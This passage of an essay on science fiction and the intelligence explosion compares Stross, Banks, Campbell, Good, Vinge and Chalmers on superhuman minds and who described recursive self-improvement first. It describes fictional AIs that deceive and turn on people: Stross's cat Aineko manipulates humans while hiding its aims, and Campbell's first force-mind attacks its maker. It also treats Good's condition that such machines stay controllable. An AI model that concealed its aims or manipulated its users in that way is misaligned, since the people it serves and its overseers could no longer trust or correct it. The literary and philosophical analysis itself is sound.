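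In the same post he objected to reading *Accelerando* as optimistic, because most of humanity is wiped out and then resurrected in mutilated form. Posting as cstross in a 2026 online discussion, he said that the whole species is extinct by the end, surviving only as simulations or memories in something "arguably not alive". Whether the last chapters have any human characters thus depends on whether a copy of a person is a person, a question that readers caught up in the family's adventures may overlook.

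The family's robot cat, Aineko, is a more intimate danger. Some of what readers learn about Economics 2.0 is the cat's opinion. But Aineko is really a vastly superintelligent machine which, Stross explained, has worked out that humans are easier to manipulate if they think they are dealing with a furry toy. He called its body "a sock puppet wielded by an abusive monster". So the characters' understanding of superhuman minds depends on one that is deceiving them. In the last chapter, Aineko tells a frightened child that it won't hurt him, and the child has no way to check. It talks in plain sentences and often gives reasons that people can follow, but it conceals its aims.

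Iain M. Banks's superhuman minds are also talkative, but kind. His novels are set in the Culture, a civilisation of some thirty trillion people in which very powerful machines called Minds run the ships and habitats. The Minds joke, gossip and give themselves silly names. The teaching notes *Utopias Module Week 12* (2008) mention a ship that deals with its human crew through a small furry animal. Aineko does the same, so people cannot tell from a friendly furry body which kind of mind they have met.

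Banks instead based his trust in the Minds on their design. In *A few notes on The Culture*, he explained that the Culture's AIs are built to want to live, to seek experience and understanding, and to find their own thinking rewarding. He accepted that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with humans, but thought suitable design could make them willing to help. He also expected an AI to think it mad and, even worse, boring to turn the universe into copies of itself.

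That last argument works only for minds that get bored. Banks gave his AIs curiosity and inferred that they would want a varied universe. That inference is reasonable within the Culture but doesn't apply to a machine built without curiosity. Other AIs have also designed the Culture's AIs for nearly all its history, so the original aims must have survived every redesign, and Banks doesn't explain how.

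Even Banks kept part of the Minds' lives out of view. In *Excession* (1996) they spend their leisure exploring imaginary universes with mathematics that no human could follow. Readers can therefore accept that they often can't predict a Mind's acts or follow its reasoning, but they have to believe that they know its aims. Otherwise the Culture would be a place where humans live at the mercy of strangers. The same teaching notes include the question of whether the humans are merely parasites on the Minds. If so, they depend on the Minds continuing to enjoy their company.

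### Whether "terrible" is justified

If nobody can know what a superhuman mind wants, calling it terrible seems as unjustified as calling it benign. The physicist Freeman Dyson held a similar view. Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* quotes his definition of God as what mind becomes once it has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". Dyson thought nobody could hope to say definitively what a mind that controlled the universe would choose to do, because he considered the question theological.

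But "terrible" in Rilke's sense is mainly a judgement about power. People can know that an angel's embrace would crush them without knowing whether the angel loves them, just as they can know that an avalanche is dangerous although snow has no aims. A mind that could dismantle planets would be dangerous to live beside for almost any purposes it might have. Whether it was likely to harm people would depend on what it was trying to do and whether they were in the way. Rilke goes beyond a judgement about power when he writes that the terror "disdains" to destroy us, because disdain is an attitude, and no one could report it without knowing the angel's mind.

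Calling such minds "benign" takes more justification, because power alone gives no reason to expect kindness. Banks attributes it to design. I. J. Good proposed a Meta-Golden Rule, which Vinge paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. A superhuman mind might follow this rule if it expected to meet a greater one. Vinge loved the idea but found it hard to say what such a mind would gain from it, and most of his friends didn't believe in it. Kindness to humans would protect the superhuman mind only if the greater one cared how it had behaved.

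All of this assumes humans stay as they are. When Vinge told a friend in robotics that the world after the singularity would be unintelligible, the friend replied that it would make sense to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and said he intended to ride it. Vinge agreed that people who amplified their own minds would understand what was happening, but he doubted how much of the original person would remain if the growth went on forever. He compared the change to growing from a fertilised egg. He was sure he understood the egg he came from as well as it had ever understood itself, but it would not have understood him. For someone who joins the superhuman minds this way, being consumed by the angel could be the same as becoming one.

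## Did science fiction describe an intelligence explosion first?

A reader could easily come away from Broderick's essay believing that science fiction got to the singularity first. The wording below is not his, but the claim would run like this:

1. Science fiction writers portrayed the singularity decades before philosophers took it up.
2. What they portrayed is what philosophers later analysed.
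3. So science fiction writers had the idea first.

Awret comes close to saying in his introduction that science fiction described an intelligence explosion first. He writes that the idea has always captured the imagination of science fiction writers, while philosophers took less interest until recently. His examples are Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), Heinlein's "Where To?" (1952) and Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956). The dates support him, but only Campbell's story fits several generations of machines into a few days. Heinlein's work is an essay of predictions about a rising curve, not about superhuman minds. In Asimov's story, computers come to design their own more capable successors, but each generation takes a million years or more, which is too slow to be an explosion.

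Philosophers also came late to the idea, so comparing science fiction with them makes its lead look large. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing warning in 1951 that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Turing, like most of the fiction, described superhuman intelligence without recursion. I. J. Good had described the recursion by 1959. Campbell was 27 years ahead of Good and 78 years ahead of Chalmers's paper.

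Chalmers grants that writers put forward many of the key ideas long ago, and he had already cited "The Last Evolution" in a footnote to his 2010 paper. But he disputes that the fiction portrayed what he analysed, a recursive intelligence explosion. He says that very few of the works Broderick discusses focus on one, and that most are simply about greater-than-human intelligence. A story can easily include such intelligence without an explosion. The genius in "Flowers for Algernon", for instance, does not go on to produce a greater one.

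### "The Last Evolution" step by step

Chalmers thinks Campbell's story comes closest to a recursive explosion, so it is the best test of his reply. *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) begins in 2538, when two million people live comfortably off the work of intelligent machines. The machines reason slowly from fact to fact and always reach the right answer eventually, but people sometimes reach it sooner, by leaps they cannot explain.

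Invaders then arrive from another star with a beam that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. The defenders destroy the first hundred ships, but nearly ten thousand more are on the way.

The existing machines respond by building a better one, F-1, which no human designs. They take a day to build it and store in it everything that people and machines have learned in all the sciences. Roal, one of the two leading human scientists, is wondering why the electron and proton in a hydrogen atom never collide. F-1 asks for his thoughts and finds in them a step that no logic could have reached, although it makes perfect sense when worked backwards.

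With this hint F-1 builds F-2, burning out its own generators. F-2 can release the energy locked in matter, and its memory has no limit. F-2 decides that F-1 isn't worth repairing because "my type is better", and takes it apart. It also builds a machine to coordinate the defence, which soon has thousands of small fighting ships in space. They lose the battle, and by the end the only living things left on Earth are Roal and his colleague Trest, under a dome F-2 made for them.

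Roal now suggests a machine made of pure force instead of metal. F-2 spends the day building a power plant nearly five hundred feet high, and that night uses it to create a mind made of force. This mind tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient, and attacks. F-2 destroys it with a beam from the power plant and creates a second, which is friendly and frightens the invaders into going home.

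That makes three generations beyond the original machines, all within a few days. F-2 turns out to be the narrator, writing about 125,000 years later. There are now countless millions of force-minds, which F-2 calls eternal and omniscient, and F-2 mentions nothing that has superseded them. Campbell doesn't explicitly say why the process stopped, but he may have meant that a mind that already knows everything has no room for improvement.

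The story does include recursive design, since F-1 designs F-2, which designs its own successor. But Chalmers's one-sentence summary, in which humans defend themselves by designing systems that design ever smarter ones, is slightly inaccurate. People built the machines' distant ancestors, but machines build F-1, and only two people are still alive when the war ends. The summary also omits Roal's hints, which matter for the comparison with an intelligence explosion. F-1 and F-2 each need a human idea before they can build their successors, so the series might have ended with F-1 if Roal had died in the first attack.

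Campbell's story avoids most of the difficulty he later raised with Vinge, because its narrator, F-2, is simple enough to tell it and the force-mind speaks only a few lines.

### What Good added

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine leaves no role for Roal. In the 1965 passage that Chalmers quotes, Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

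Like Campbell, Good thought computers were faster and more accurate than people, but people had more imagination. An ultraintelligent machine, however, would by definition have the better imagination too. It would not need a hint from a person or an invasion to set it to work. Good gives a reason to expect any machine above a certain level to start a series of improving machines, whereas Campbell describes one series that happened to improve. Good's argument still needs the assumption that the gains don't dwindle to nothing, which Chalmers later tried to supply.

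Campbell and Good also used the word "last" differently. Campbell's last evolution produces a final kind of being, while Good's last invention is only the last one that people have to make. Good set no limit on what the machines might build afterwards.

Quotations of Good's passage often leave out its final condition, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat restores it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Campbell had already dramatised the danger when the first force-mind turned on its maker, F-2. F-2 survives because it still controls the power plant, which is luck or good engineering but not a general solution. Barrat also restores the first sentence of Good's paper, which says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early; in Campbell's story, the machine that could have saved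 humanity arrives about a day late.

Good's next remark is probably the best evidence for the priority claim. According to *Good 1964*, a blog post that reproduces the paragraph, he found it curious that people so seldom made "this point" outside science fiction, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". So the man who usually gets the credit for the intelligence explosion was himself pointing to science fiction writers. But the remark comes straight after the condition about control, so "this point" could mean the explosion, the danger of losing control, or both. He names no story in the paragraph.

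Good seems to have reached the idea mostly through technical work. He and Turing had talked about intelligent machines while breaking codes during the Second World War, and he told an interviewer in 1996 that he wrote the paper after studying artificial neural networks, computer models loosely patterned on the brain. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Barrat therefore dates the birth of the intelligence explosion too late when he traces it to talks Good gave in 1962. Good thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

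### Recursion in other fiction

Other early stories resembled "The Last Evolution." *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of self-reproducing machines in early twentieth-century writing, describes S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), which projects the accelerating pace of invention into a far future where machines learn to design their own offspring and humanity dies out. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), robot weapons left to manufacture themselves start designing new, more convincingly human models.

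Campbell's later story "The Machine" (1935) may be closer to Good's idea than the one Chalmers picked. The people of another planet build a thinking machine and tell it to make better versions of itself. Campbell was less interested in the improvement than in its effect on the people, who let the machine do everything for them and decline until it decides to leave for their own good.

Recursion requires more than machines that build machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the work in the factory that produces robots, but they follow a human inventor's formula and cannot replace it when it is lost. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* calls a remarkable prophecy of the rise of machines, also lacks recursion. Butler imagined machines evolving as living things do, only much faster, but with people doing the work of improving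 them. In a 1933 story by Laurence Manning that takes up Butler's idea, a robot finds it funny that humans think they are in charge of this arrangement.

| Work | Superhuman minds | Accelerating change | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, *Erewhon* (1872) | Predicted, but none appears | Partly: machines develop faster than living things | No: people improve the machines |
| Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | Yes | Yes: machines solve a centuries-old problem overnight | Yes: three generations, two of them with human hints |
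| Vinge, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) | Implied, but gone | Implied, before the story's main events | Not shown |
| Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | Yes | Mostly replaced by regions with different limits | A minor element at most |
| Stross, *Accelerando* (2005) | Yes | Yes, throughout | In the background: the human characters see the results |

The last column supports Chalmers. He also finds less recursion in Vinge than one might expect. The surprise is reasonable, since Vinge named the singularity and, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway".

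Recursion is probably scarce in fiction because of the storytelling problem that Vinge described. SF Encyclopedia lists ways around it, such as ending the story before the takeoff, beginning it long afterwards or watching from outside. These leave out the period when one generation of machines designs the next, so the scarcity is weak evidence that the writers had never thought of recursion.

### Whether the definition decides the matter

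Broderick has a good reply to Chalmers, which is that Vinge's singularity was always broader than an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) allowed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including people working so closely with computers that they might count as superhuman themselves, and biologists finding ways to improve the human brain. Neither of these routes requires the new mind to design a better one. Vinge also wrote that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", which is very close to Broderick's "opacity". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, without mentioning recursion.

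Far more fiction qualifies on this definition. Vinge cited Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, for example, in which biological technology rapidly turns people into something posthuman. Chalmers would not exclude the story for being about biology, since his "intelligent systems" include humans, but he would want to know whether each generation creates a more intelligent one. Broderick could fairly object that a philosopher who joined the discussion in 2010 has no special right to decide what Vinge's word means. Chalmers acknowledges the looser usage and says only that he will not follow it.

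But the wider definition doesn't establish that science fiction described an intelligence explosion first. It counts more stories as singularity stories without showing that they describe the mechanism Chalmers analysed. The fiction does anticipate him on the results of an intelligence explosion, such as minds far above ours and the trouble people would have living with them. Chalmers says that others had already discussed his paper's main themes many times.

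Good connected the narrow and wide senses before either had a name. He expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way", so for him recursive self-improvement would make the future impossible to foresee.

### How the idea reached Chalmers

Campbell could have had the idea first without influencing anybody who later argued for it. Chalmers has described his own sources. He began thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. The idea felt like his own, but he thinks others probably influenced him, and he had certainly come across *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec that discusses it. By 1996 he was defending the possibility on Australian television against two AI researchers. He first saw the word "singularity" in 1997 on Eliezer Yudkowsky's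 website, where he also found the idea of combining an intelligence explosion with ever-faster computers.

Chalmers's account mentions no science fiction, although the word he found in 1997 had come from a science fiction writer. Memory is a poor guide to influence, as Chalmers admits when he doubts his own feeling of originality, and Moravec or Hofstadter's students may well have read Campbell. Still, nothing in Chalmers's account or Good's traces back to "The Last Evolution", so the story seems to have anticipated the idea rather than inspired it. Vinge has a much better claim to have passed the idea on, but he did so mainly through an essay that quoted Good.

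A history of the fiction could help trace such connections if it recorded who read what. Broderick's essay doesn't seem to have prompted anyone to try, and it drew little response apart from Chalmers's paragraph and Awret's footnote. The LessWrong comment *Damien Broderick paper* quotes its passages on opacity and on Stine. The commenter complains that most of the rest is summaries of singularity scenarios, but liked the descriptions of *Accelerando*, except that they miss that the robot cat is obviously narrating the whole book. The complaint is a bit harsh, since the essay was for philosophers, many of whom would not have known the stories. But summaries can settle whether fiction came first only if they track who designs whom, and Chalmers found little recursion.

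### What fiction passes on

More recent scholars have asked how stories affect people's thinking about AI, which matters more in practice than who was first. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, accepts that science fiction has inspired several generations of scientists and engineers. He worries that it can also "sweeten" certain concepts, making them standard whether or not they are valid and crowding out alternatives. He thinks stories may supply metaphors for thought experiments but not sound forecasts, because writers create them as popular drama.

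This is a useful warning against treating a long history as support. If ten writers imagined runaway machines before Good, that does not show that machines can run away, and it may make the idea seem more plausible than the arguments warrant. Grba's evidence for the influence itself is weaker. He lists admired authors and mentions university courses that teach AI through fiction, but in his discussion of science fiction he does not trace any particular research decision to a story. His own short history of runaway AI omits Campbell. It starts with von Neumann, who considered the idea in the 1940s and rejected it, and continues through Good to Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge.

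Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, give more specific evidence about Banks's Culture novels. Elon Musk registered his family office as Excession, the title of one of the novels. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series the best picture of a future after human-level AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited *The Player of Games* in an essay on what powerful AI could achieve. Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels gave these men a ready-made vision with which to explain and justify what they built. They do not think the novels determined what the men built. This caution is sensible, since readers may take vocabulary from a favourite novel to describe plans they would have had anyway.

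They also quote Stross's complaint that technology billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for a road map. The problem with Banks is a little different, because he meant the Culture to be attractive. But he left out how the Minds stayed kind through so many redesigns, which is what anyone hoping to build such a future would most need to know.
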